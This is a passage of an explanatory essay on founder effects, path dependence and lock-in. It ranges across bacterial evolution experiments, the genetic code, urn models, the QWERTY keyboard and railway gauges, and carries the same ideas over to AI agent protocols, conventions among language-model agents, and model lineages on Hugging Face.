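Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, and the first steps took as few as 12 generations. They concluded that the trait was rare in Lenski's flasks because of the experimental conditions. Six of the 46 came from the strain that founded Lenski's populations, so no long period of earlier evolution had prepared them to use citrate. One of those six arose in broth equivalent to Lenski's.

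The main difference was time. Some of their flasks contained only citrate. In others, a little glucose or glycerol supported about six generations of growth, but the researchers waited a week before moving the bacteria to fresh broth. Once the other food ran out, a cell that could use citrate even slightly had days to grow while its neighbours could not. The six mutants from Lenski's strain appeared after 63 days, or roughly 60 generations.

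Blount and Lenski replied in an essay on Lenski's blog, which was discussed on the biology blog Sandwalk (2016). In their 2018 review with Losos, they observe that isolating the new mutants took prolonged, intense and focused selection. The original result, that some ancestors produced citrate users and others did not, therefore still holds for the original conditions. Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, judged the dispute to be more about semantics than science, but it has continued. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) explain that their statement that the long-term experiment refuted Gould referred to Lenski's own early impression that all twelve populations were following one path.

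The disagreement has practical consequences for AI. Lenski's flasks resemble a market that rewards overall success, where a useful ability may go undiscovered for a long time because other improvements bring gains sooner. Van Hofwegen and colleagues acted more like a developer who trains a model for one missing ability. A founding lineage's lack of an ability is therefore weak evidence that its descendants will lack it too, since anyone who wants the ability can select for it directly.

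One of the strains that Van Hofwegen and colleagues tested lacked the gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, and direct selection never produced a citrate user from it. The other strains already had the gene and only had to switch it on in the presence of oxygen. A missing feature limits AI developers less often, since they can copy it from other lineages.

### The pattern across experiments

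Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 evolution experiments on 17 species. They did not attempt a formal meta-analysis because the experiments differed too much in design. In 35, identical populations evolved side by side. Fourteen gave populations different histories before moving them to a common environment, and five restarted evolution from stored ancestors (some experiments used more than one design).

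Fitness was the most repeatable outcome. Populations that reached similar fitness often had different traits, and their mutations differed even more, though often in the same genes. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports an especially clear case, in which the viruses' history remained visible in their genes but not in their traits. The survey also suggests that populations converge less readily under selection the longer they have been apart and the more their earlier environments differed. Closely related founders usually adapt in similar ways.

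This last pattern complicates Conway Morris's argument, because relatives may converge either because the environment permits only one good solution or because they inherited the same limits from a common ancestor. Blount cites work on self-copying computer programs in which programs with no prior history evolved towards many different, well-adapted end states, but the range of possible end states narrowed as the programs accumulated history. If today's AI models came to behave alike under competition, their common ancestry in similar architectures and training text might explain it as well as the market does.

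Evolution can also depend on history and still be predictable. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* finds that separate populations acquired many of the same mutations, even though some of these were beneficial only after certain others had occurred. If the earlier mutations recur reliably, the later ones that depend on them do too.

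*Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* describes an experiment with four natural strains of *E. coli*. The researchers kept an unaltered version of each strain and made three others, each with one added beneficial mutation. They then evolved three populations of each of the 16 types in each of four environments for 2,000 generations, for a total of 192 populations. Both the old differences between strains and the added mutations affected how fitness evolved, but only the added mutations did so in a predictable pattern. A founder's deeper ancestry may therefore influence the outcome in ways that nobody choosing founders can plan for.

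### Arriving first

These experiments all tested what a lineage can become when it competes mostly with its own relatives. In the wild, the outcome also depends on which species are already there. Ecologists call it a priority effect when the order in which species arrive changes which ones end up living in a place.

Tadashi Fukami, in *Historical Contingency in Community Assembly* (2015), sorts the ways that species' arrival order affects a community into two groups. In niche preemption, early arrivals use up resources that later ones need. In niche modification, early arrivals change the conditions that later ones face. For example, some bacteria that reach a flower's nectar first make it more acidic, which hinders yeasts that arrive afterwards.

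Modification can help latecomers too. Another of Lenski's twelve populations split into two types before generation 6,000. One grows faster on glucose but dies in larger numbers once the glucose is gone. The other does well by feeding on the first type's remains, and the two have coexisted ever since.

Fukami argues that arrival order matters only if the pool of possible colonists includes species that can affect one another in these ways, and if early arrivals multiply fast enough to fill or alter the habitat before the next ones come. Similarly, the effect of a head start among AI systems depends on how quickly the leader can use it. Suppose the first capable AI agents need a year to win long contracts for computing power, or to persuade businesses to redesign their websites around them. A rival that appears after three months would find most of the computing power and businesses still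 available, while one that appears after three years may not.

### The genetic code

The genetic code is the oldest candidate for a lasting accident in evolution. Genes specify proteins in three-letter units called codons. The code assigns each of the 64 codons either to one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, or to a stop signal. Almost all organisms use the same assignments.

Francis Crick, in *The Origin of the Genetic Code* (1968), considered whether the assignment of codons to amino acids was a "frozen accident". Once an organism makes many proteins, reassigning a codon changes every protein whose gene contains it, and some of those changes will probably be fatal. The code could therefore have become fixed whether or not it was any good.

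The genetic code is very good at limiting the damage from single-letter errors. In *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million* (1998), Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst generated a million alternative codes by shuffling the amino acids among the existing groups of codons. For each code, they calculated how much a single-letter error typically changes an amino acid's affinity for water, giving more weight to the errors that cells make most often. Only one of the million alternatives limited this change better than the real code did.

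That result is hard to reconcile with a purely random code, but the code may still have frozen well short of the best possible version. Selection may have improved it while organisms were simple, before it became too difficult to change. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to shuffle 20 amino acids among 20 groups of codons. If one in a million of these is better than the actual code, something like two trillion better codes exist, though this estimate is very rough because it rests on finding a single better code. Steven Massey argued in 2008 that even the improvement might not have required selection for error control, because similar amino acids could have received similar codons as a by-product of the way the code expanded.

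The exceptions fit Crick's explanation well. Human mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy, have their own small set of genes and read one of the usual stop signals as an amino acid. They make only 13 proteins from those genes, so a change to their genetic code affected far fewer proteins.

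## Increasing returns, standards and conventions

The genetic code is hard to change because so many proteins depend on it, and technical standards can last for a similar reason. A railway can't easily change its track width while its wagons and its neighbours' lines still use the old one. In such cases, competition may protect an early lead because each newcomer does better by joining the majority.

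Economists say an option has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive as more people or organizations adopt it. Manufacturers get better at making a product as they make more of it, users can exchange files with more people, and other companies start selling accessories. If many businesses use one AI agent, programmers will write more tools for it, which gives the next business a reason to choose it too.

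### Drawing balls from an urn

The mathematician George Pólya devised a simple model of self-reinforcing adoption. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. The share of each colour swings widely at first, then less and less, and finally settles.

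Suppose the urn holds n balls, of which r are red. The next draw adds a red ball with probability r/n, so the expected red share afterwards is:

(r + r/n) / (n + 1) = r/n

Red's expected share therefore always equals its starting share. Adding one red ball at the start raises its expected final share from 1/2 to 2/3, but adding it when there are already 100 balls of each colour raises it only to 101/201, or about 0.502. The early ball raises the expected share about 67 times as much as the late one. It also raises red's chance of ending up in the majority from 50 to 75 percent, while the late ball raises it to only 53 percent.

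Expected shares stay constant both in Pólya's urn and among neutral traits in the Moran process. In the Moran process one variant eventually takes over, whereas both colours survive in the urn because nobody removes a ball. The political scientist Scott Page (2005) notes in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* that the urn can settle at any ratio, such as 80 to 20 or 63 to 37.

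The feedback must be stronger for one colour to take over the whole urn. Suppose the odds of drawing red are the square of the ratio of red to blue, so that two red balls and one blue give red a 4/5 chance instead of 2/3. One colour's share then approaches 100 percent, but nobody can tell at the start which colour.

Feedback can also work against the leader, as when customers insist on a second supplier in case the first one fails. In one of Page's examples, each draw from an urn adds a ball of the opposite colour, and the shares return to one half whatever the urn held at first. Early draws influence what happens next, but not where the process ends. Page warns that people often show that early events influence later ones and conclude that they determine the final outcome.

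### How one technology takes the market

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled buyers who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Arthur published the model in 1989, and the economic historian Douglas Puffert reproduces a numerical version in *Path Dependence*. Buyers who prefer A initially get a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and these payoffs are reversed for buyers who prefer B. Each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to the next buyer's payoff from it.

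At first, all buyers follow their own taste, so A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each adoption. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, its popularity outweighs the difference in taste, and from then on even buyers who prefer B choose A. On average, it takes a little over 400 buyers for one technology to lock in. If A starts with ten extra adopters, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 75 percent.

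If adoption instead makes a technology less attractive, buyers switch to whichever technology has fallen behind. The market then splits evenly, and early chance events stop mattering. Hydroelectric power can work this way, because builders use the best dam sites first.

The model also gives a reason to act early. At the start, a subsidy of just over 2 makes a buyer who prefers A choose B. Once A has 500 adopters and B has 200, even a buyer who prefers B gets 58 from A and 30 from B. The subsidy for B then has to exceed 28 to change that buyer's choice, and the required amount grows with every further adoption of A.

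These results depend on the assumptions that buyers must choose as soon as their old equipment wears out, that they care only about past adoptions, and that nobody owns either technology. The benefits of adoption must also keep growing, since Arthur found that two technologies can share the market if those benefits level off. If buyers care about future adoptions, a standard may win just because everyone expects it to.

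The market can also lock in the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, all buyers have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 units to the first buyer and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B is worth only 4 to the first buyer but gains 3 for every ten, so everyone chooses A. After 90 adoptions the next buyer gets 19, but would have got 31 if everyone had chosen B. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that an owner of B could sell it below cost at first. With these numbers, the owner would need to pay the first 20 buyers a total of just over 63 units, and later buyers would choose B without a subsidy. The owner could then raise the price and recover the money.

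Arthur compared this process to the founder effect in genetics, in a passage quoted on the blog Snarkmarket. Early luck plays a similar role in both, but in Arthur's model a technology also gains protection from being common, which a neutral gene does not.

### The typewriter keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard comes up in most arguments about lock-in. The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose typewriter tended to jam when someone typed quickly. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jams, and mechanics at the Remington company finished the layout in 1873. By the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Other typewriters soon avoided the jams in different ways, and some had what David considered a more sensible layout. Yet between 1895 and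 1905, the main manufacturers of those machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

In David's account, touch typing spread from the late 1880s, and people first learned it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Their skill was useful only on machines with the same layout. As more typists learned QWERTY, employers had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which in turn gave more people a reason to learn it. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

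David also reported that a rival layout, which August Dvorak patented in the 1930s, was much better. According to US Navy experiments in the 1940s, retraining a typist on it paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) attacked this part of David's account in *The Fable of the Keys*, finding virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior.

*Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in Reason magazine, describes the Navy report. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's layout went from 32 to 56 words per minute, a gain of 75 percent, while 18 who practised on QWERTY gained 28 percent. But the report measured the Dvorak group's starting speed by the first test and the QWERTY group's by the average of the first four, which cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent on his layout and was the Navy's leading expert on such studies. Earle Strong, a professor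 at Pennsylvania State University, reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

Strong ran a better-controlled test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists practised on Dvorak's layout for four hours a day and needed more than 25 days to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten typists of similar skill who practised on QWERTY.

Liebowitz and Margolis are convincing about the Navy study, but they don't show that QWERTY won on merit. They found that typists on other keyboards also won speed contests in the 1880s, which disproves a popular story that a single contest decided the outcome. Puffert points out that David's explanation was based on typing instruction, and that Liebowitz and Margolis offered no evidence that rival manufacturers trained enough typists at the time.

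The remaining disagreement is about a small difference in speed. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most, while the design expert Donald Norman estimated about 10 percent. If relearning takes 100 hours and then saves 10 percent of typing time, a typist recovers that time after about 1,000 hours of typing. If it saves 2 percent, that takes 5,000 hours. Few people would switch, particularly if they sometimes had to use other people's keyboards.

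Under ordinary selection, a rival with a 5 percent advantage would overtake an incumbent with 99 percent of the population in 94 generations. Dvorak's keyboard layout may have had an advantage of about that size, but it never displaced QWERTY because a user who switches gives up compatibility at once. A much better keyboard might have won. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), by Jane Takes On History, describes a 2009 laboratory experiment in which the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. Increasing returns can probably protect a slightly inferior standard for a very long time, but a far inferior one is much less secure.

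### When lock-in does harm

Path dependence need not make anyone worse off. Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* with the contest between the VHS and Betamax video cassette formats. If the formats were equally good, the victory of VHS was arbitrary but harmless. If Betamax later proved better in ways nobody could have foreseen, buyers might regret the result, but they made no mistake given what they knew. Lock-in is a harmful and avoidable error only if people could feasibly have recognised and adopted the better option but didn't.

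Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that avoidable errors of this kind last long, because someone can usually profit by correcting them. They also argue that VHS beat Betamax because its tapes ran longer. Early Betamax cassettes could not hold a whole American football game.

Britain's coal wagons are a better candidate for an avoidable error. The mines owned many of the small wagons that ran on the railways, and old regulations required the railways to carry them or pay heavy compensation. Puffert reports the historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger, railway-owned wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and no single company could arrange that. The small wagons survived until the government nationalised both the mines and the railways after the Second World War. Whether even this error was avoidable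 depends on what it would have cost to change the regulations sooner, which Scott did not estimate.

A standard can also outlive everything that was first built to it. The engineer George Stephenson had worked on a coal tramway near Newcastle with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and he used the same width for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Stephenson's gauge is now standard on more than half of the world's railways. All the equipment from his time has gone out of use, but the gauge survived because new track and wagons had to fit those already in use. Many engineers would now choose a wider gauge, but not if it meant paying to convert existing railways.

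A lock-in that is harmless to a standard's users can still matter to other people. Two sets of rules for contracts between AI agents might be equally quick and cheap for the traders, yet differ in how easily an outsider can trace who is responsible for a fraud. Competition for traders would not favour either set, so whichever came first could last. This may be the most promising kind of lock-in for someone who wants to influence which rules are adopted first, because the better rules would face no competitive disadvantage.

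### Protocols for AI agents

AI agents already have technical standards. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. It specifies how an AI application finds and uses outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's database. Connecting ten applications to 100 tools takes up to 1,000 separate connectors without a common protocol, but only 110 with one, because each application and each tool needs a single connector. The protocol becomes more useful to applications as more tools support it, and more useful to toolmakers as more applications do.

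Anthropic's competitors quickly adopted its Model Context Protocol. OpenAI announced support in March 2025, and Google DeepMind did so in April. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had founded within the Linux Foundation. Competitors may be more willing to build on a standard that none of them controls.

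MCP has two of the three features that David found in the typewriter market, because applications and tools must be compatible and the benefits grow with adoption. The third, investment that is hard to reverse, is much weaker. A connector is usually a thin layer of software around a tool that already works, and a toolmaker can support two protocols at once or use a program that translates between them. Typists had to spend weeks relearning, but a company may need only to generate and test a new connector, and coding agents can write much of that software.

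Switching is harder when other systems or laws depend on the protocol. A bank may have built its security checks, access permissions and audit records around the way agents currently request data. It would have to review all of these before switching, even if the new connector were free. Laws that refer to a particular protocol would make switching harder still. The details of a message format are therefore probably easier to replace than assumptions built into many systems, such as whether an agent must identify the person it works for.

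A protocol's success also does little to spread the other traits of the lineage that introduced it. Once OpenAI's models could use the same tools as Anthropic's, MCP could spread without giving Anthropic's models, or their values, any lasting advantage. Biological hitchhiking depends on traits being inherited together, but other developers can adopt an open standard without adopting the traits of the models it was introduced with. A company that wanted its models to benefit from its standard would have to keep the standard closed, which would probably slow its adoption.

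### Conventions and occasional errors

Some conventions last even though switching would not require replacing any equipment or software. People follow them because others do, as when drivers keep to one side of the road. Suppose agents can settle disputes by convention A or B. If a share p of the population uses A, an agent using A earns 4p, while an agent using B always earns 3. The payoffs are equal when p is 0.75, so a population that starts above 75 percent A moves towards all A, and one that starts below it moves towards all B. Agents earn more when everyone uses A, but B is safer for an agent who doubts what the others will do.

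Both outcomes are stable as long as agents always choose the option with the higher payoff. In 1993 the economist Peyton Young, and separately Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, asked what happens if agents occasionally make mistakes or experiment. A population may then leave a convention by chance if enough agents deviate at about the same time. It leaves A if just over 25 percent of agents deviate, but leaves B only if more than 75 percent do. So if deviations are rare, the population spends almost all its time at B in the long run, whichever convention it started with.

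This result seems to favour the fatalist, and the convention that wins in the long run is the one that has the lower payoff. Page explains the general principle behind it, which is that a process's long-run pattern doesn't depend on where it began if the process has a finite number of states, can get from any state to any other, and follows rules that never change. But the process may take an extremely long time to reach that pattern.

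Suppose 20 agents each look at what everyone did in the previous round, choose the convention that would have worked best, and deviate by mistake 5 percent of the time. If they all start with convention A, at least six must deviate in the same round to tip the population to B. This happens about once in 3,000 rounds, or once in two days at one round a minute. With 100 agents, at least 26 must deviate together, which takes about 700,000 years on average. Returning from B to A takes far longer.

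The economist Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that a safer convention can spread far faster if agents deal only with their neighbours. If the same 100 agents form a ring and each deals only with the agents on either side, an agent with one neighbour using B now expects 2 from A and 3 from B, so it switches to B. Two adjacent agents choosing B by mistake are therefore enough for it to spread, and it typically takes over the whole ring in less than an hour.

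With the same payoffs, a starting convention among AI agents could be nearly permanent or hardly last at all, depending on how the agents interact. It would be hard to displace in a large market where every agent responds to the overall average. If the agents dealt mainly with small groups of regular partners, a safer alternative could establish itself in one group and spread. Real agents may also coordinate a change deliberately, which neither calculation includes.

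### Conventions among language models

Experiments show that language models form conventions without central instruction. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each step, two randomly paired agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents could see the results of their last five games but were not told that they belonged to a wider group. All agents in a group ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama.

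The groups settled on a single letter, within 15 rounds for all but the oldest model. Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that had shown no significant preference at the start. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time in their first game and about 56 percent in their third. After one sequence of two failed matches they chose M 85 percent of the time, but after the same sequence with the letters swapped they chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Later games amplified this advantage for M until the group agreed on it.

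Ashery and colleagues then tested how hard it was to overturn a convention. They filled every agent's memory with successful games on one letter and added committed agents that always played the other. With Llama 3, as few as 2 percent of the agents could convert the rest, while with Llama 2 it could take 67 percent. A similar experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25 percent. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents. How much a head start helps a convention may therefore depend on the model, and with some models it may not help at all.

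Chance has less influence on which convention a group adopts when the group is larger. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied four models and eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". Running thousands of live agents would have been too expensive, so they measured how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history of up to five games, then simulated agents that followed these probabilities. For one pair of words, groups based on GPT-4o agreed on the more successful word in 60 percent of runs with three agents, 72 percent with ten, 98 percent with 100 and virtually all runs with 1,000.

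Above a certain size, all groups of the same model that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. This may be evidence that accidents cancel out in large populations, but the word chosen still depended on the model. Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences. If one lineage supplied most of the agents in a market, tendencies of that lineage that don't appear in single agents could decide the market's conventions.

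These groups also started with empty memories, so they show which convention a new population would form, not whether an established population would give up its own. The mathematical analysis by Flint and colleagues suggests that it sometimes would not. For some models and word pairs, agreement on either word is stable even in an infinitely large population, so a large group that already used the less successful word could keep using it.

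Cooperation can also depend on how a group begins. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game in which one gives up resources and another receives twice as much. The highest-earning agents survived into the next generation, and new agents learned from their strategies. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative than those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and GPT-4o groups cooperated least. These models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the finding that separate runs of the same model also diverged, which Vallinder and Hughes took as a sign of sensitivity to initial conditions.

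## Which AI lineages are copied first

If most agents in a market run on the same model, that model's tendencies can determine the market's conventions. The number of lineages supplying the population therefore matters, as does whether the first ones to spread can keep their lead. Robin Hanson has made an unusually detailed forecast of a population with very few founders, though it concerns emulated human brains rather than language models. An emulation, or "em", is a computer model of one person's brain, accurate enough to talk and work as that person would.

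In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) calls all the copies of one person a clan and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, though the number is a rough guess. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan quotes him as expecting most ems to descend from "a few hundred humans".

This concentration arises mainly because copying removes the limit on how much work one person can do. Today the best lawyer in a city can serve only a limited number of clients, and the rest go to other lawyers. An employer could keep copying an em as long as there was work for it. Hanson told Gizmodo that someone could train one em as a lawyer and then make a billion copies, and that small gains in efficiency would displace more workers as a result. Training would also cost less per worker. If training an em costs a million dollars and the employer makes a million copies, training costs one dollar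 per copy.

The founders also need to be willing to work for little. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer who agrees to make copies of herself as long as each one can earn enough for a life worth living. She keeps making copies until wages fall to that minimum. Many of the previous contract lawyers lose their jobs, and her copies make up a large part of the profession. This happens even if most other emulated people refuse to copy themselves on such terms. But Hanson expected large families of copies to be at a disadvantage in creative trades because their members would be so similar.

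Once a few clans are common, new ones may find it hard to enter. Hanson expects the leading clans to know one another very well and to discriminate against less common clans, which would give the leading clans increasing returns. In *Variations*, a later chapter of the book, he predicts that the top clans' share of jobs and capital will slowly rise, partly because of luck in how much capital each clan holds and partly because employers will learn which clan is best at which job.

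The people copied first may not be the ones copied most. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to use people at the peak of their careers, while later scans use young people who are better at learning. The later clans could then displace the first. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson attributes the concentration of copies among a few people to strong competition, which favours those best suited to the jobs that ems (brain emulations) do. An objection published on Econlib (2016) is that employers who can choose so few people might choose the most "robot-like", such as humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, which would make most of Hanson's detailed account of em society wrong. On either view, employers choose founders for their usefulness, so the traits that make them useful spread by selection rather than by accident.

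Copying an em (an emulated human brain) for its skills also copies the rest of its personality. Hanson assumes that people will understand brains too poorly to make more than a limited set of tweaks to an em. If the best contract lawyer happens to distrust governments, a billion copies of that lawyer will distrust them too. Developers can change language models much more easily, so a model's descendants may keep fewer of its original traits.

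### Model families on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish AI models for others to download and modify. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected its records on 1.86 million models. A record may list a model's parent, licence, task and supported languages. They used the parents to draw family trees and treated the other entries as traits that a child might inherit.

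Some family trees are nearly 40 generations deep, but many branches end immediately. IBM's Granite 3.1 model has 146 recorded descendants, including 18 direct children. Thirteen of these are quantised versions, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and five are fine-tuned. The other 128 descendants all come from two of the fine-tuned models, so a developer who had changed either one early on could have influenced a large part of the family.

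Models in the same family have more similar records than models picked at random. Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tuned siblings were, on average, more similar to each other than to their parent, which is the reverse of what random mutation would predict. If each child kept 80 percent of its parent's traits and changed the rest independently, it would share 80 percent of its traits with its parent but only about 64 percent with a sibling, because either sibling could have changed any given trait.

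Developers must therefore change models often and tend to change them in the same direction. If two developers each turn a model that supports 20 languages into an English-only one, the results will be more like each other than like the original. The languages that models support did drift strongly towards English. The descriptions that come with models also became shorter, with a child's description about half as long as its parent's.

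When one model was derived from another, the licence changed about 15 percent of the time. Laufer and colleagues ranked 20 common licences so that 84 percent of these changes went from a higher-ranked licence to a lower-ranked one. Most of the licences at the top were restrictive, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, while those at the bottom mostly let people use and modify a model freely. Some of these changes may break the original terms. Gemma's licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same agreement.

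A founder's licence may be a poor way to impose lasting rules on its descendants. If 15 percent of licences changed in each generation and none changed back, 44 percent of models in the fifth generation would still have the founder's licence. The developers who make these changes seem to care more about openness than about the small risk that someone will enforce the old terms.

Hugging Face records contain what developers wrote about their models, which may differ from how the models behave. Software can also make sibling models look alike by filling in the same entries for both. About 30 percent of derived models have descriptions containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The study is good evidence that the preferences of users and developers can quickly change a lineage's visible traits. But a fine-tuned model could lose its parent's licence and most of its languages while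 keeping its parent's tendency to flatter users.

### Models that can see

Some traits are much harder to change. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the same records to study how open models came to handle images. The records tag some models as text generators and others as vision-language models, which take images and produce text about them. Only 50 of the 22,928 fine-tuned versions of text generators (0.218 percent) were vision-language models. The rate was even lower among models made by merging or quantising text models.

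Once a lineage could handle images, its descendants usually kept the ability. About 66 percent of the fine-tuned versions of vision-language models were also vision-language models. Of the 1,063 fine-tuned vision-language models, 1,005 (94.5 percent) had a vision-language model as their parent.

Donut, a model from the Korean company Naver, was the parent in 28.2 percent of the cases where one vision-language model was fine-tuned into another, and the top three parents together accounted for 48.9 percent. These shares imply about 1,480 cases, but Cebrian reports 1,005 elsewhere, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Fine-tuning was most concentrated in the early period and later drew on a wider range of parents.

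Cebrian calls this a founder effect, in which rare events introduce an ability and the lineages that have it then expand. This happens largely because a text model needs an additional component to process images, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't add one, so a developer who wants a model to read X-rays will usually start with one that already accepts pictures. The time between a family's first text model and its first vision-language version varied greatly. It was about a month for Gemma and about 26 months for the Chinese GLM family.

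The records probably make the lineages look more separate than they are. Around 60 percent of vision-language models have no recorded parent, but many of these apparent founders contain an earlier text model. For example, the second most prolific parent in Cebrian's ranking is a version of the vision-language model LLaVA whose name includes "mistral-7b", the text model inside it. Such apparent founders may have inherited a great deal from a text lineage, including its way of talking to users. Developers also report parents voluntarily, so some links are missing. Cebrian acknowledges both problems.

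Donut is a specialised model for reading documents, so its large share of descendants shows that developers wanted document readers, not that Donut outcompeted general-purpose chat models.

Researchers can check the recorded family trees by comparing how models behave. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave 305 language models 600 prompts from six standard test sets. They used another model to turn the meaning of each answer into a list of numbers, joined the lists for each model and compressed the result into a short profile. Models that give similar answers have similar profiles, and comparing them revealed relationships that the models' documentation had left out. Similar answers can suggest where a parent may be missing, but they don't prove descent, since two companies may have trained unrelated models on much the same text.

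### How quickly a leading model loses its place

An early lead in descendants can disappear within a year. Black Forest Labs released the image generator FLUX.1-dev in August 2024. By July 2025 it had more direct children than any other model on Hugging Face, including models that had been there for years. Laufer and colleagues also found that the ten largest families followed S-shaped growth curves, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off.

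Vision-language models show similar turnover. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision came out within a month of each other in 2024. In Cebrian's ranking of the 15 most prolific parents, two sizes of Qwen2-VL account for 11.2 percent of the descent and the Llama model for 2.3 percent. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-VL in January 2025, and by July it had reached 17.9 percent. These are running totals, so the new model had more recorded fine-tuning after about six months than its predecessor had since its own release. The text models in these families may have turned over at a different rate.

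Even so, Alibaba's lineage kept growing while one of its models lost its lead. Developers can carry data, training methods and ideas about good behaviour from one model to the next, even if they train each from scratch. Laufer and colleagues would count the two Qwen releases as separate families, because the records link models only when a developer reports that one was made from another. For someone who wants to influence which traits last, what a leading developer carries forward may matter more than the exact weights of its first successful model.

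### Ancestry and behaviour in a simulated market

Hugging Face's records can't show whether competition would have produced the same behaviour from different founders. Pilgrim and colleagues could test this in their arithmetic market because they knew which founder every agent descended from. The founders in each run were 20 rewritten versions of the same two-sentence prompt.

| Rule | Agents replaced per round | Founding lineages left at the end | Share of the largest lineage | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
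|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for each mistake | 0.74 | 5.1 | 47% | 312, then 443 |
| Charge for each token | 1.99 | 1.3 | 93% | 309, then 160 |
| Random replacement | 2 | 6.7 | 32% | 310, then 383 |

When tokens cost money, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder in eight of the ten runs. Turnover alone can't explain this, because random replacement removed just as many agents per round but never reduced a population to one lineage.

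The founders wrote an average of 309 tokens per answer, which cost them 309 units, but earned only 100. At that rate, an agent with 1,000 units goes bankrupt in the fifth round. An agent that writes fewer than 100 tokens per answer makes a profit every time. Lineages with unusually short answers therefore survived and were copied to replace the others.

Each of the ten runs kept very few founders, but the market's rule led them all to the same terse, inaccurate behaviour. The number of tokens per answer fell in every run, and accuracy rose in none. By the end, the prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". If the identity of the surviving founder had decided how the population behaved, some runs should have gone a different way.

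In the market with fines for mistakes, about five founding lineages survived on average, and accuracy still reached 94 percent. Several ancestors had led to much the same behaviour. Strong selection can leave a population with a single ancestor, and so can an extreme founder effect. Telling the two apart requires comparing populations with different founders, as Pilgrim and colleagues did.

All the agents did share one influential ancestor, the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it determined what they lost when the token market rewarded short answers. The market did not charge for accuracy, but accuracy collapsed because the model usually had to write out its working to get the answer right. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, and it was about as strong under each of the three rules. The same charge on tokens might have left accuracy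 intact if the agents had run on a model that could do such sums without writing anything down.

Founders had little chance to make a lasting difference in the experiment. Their prompts were closely related, and the agents never traded or talked with one another, so no agent could benefit from behaving like the majority. Pilgrim and colleagues also compared the runs only on accuracy and token use. The surviving prompts may have differed in tone, or in other instructions that had little effect on either measure, and a founder's influence would be most likely to last in such traits.

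Rewriting itself also seemed to change the prompts, since average accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent even when replacement was random. Ten runs were too few to rule out chance, but rewriting may tend to make prompts more elaborate. If so, the token market overcame that tendency.

### When programs design their successors

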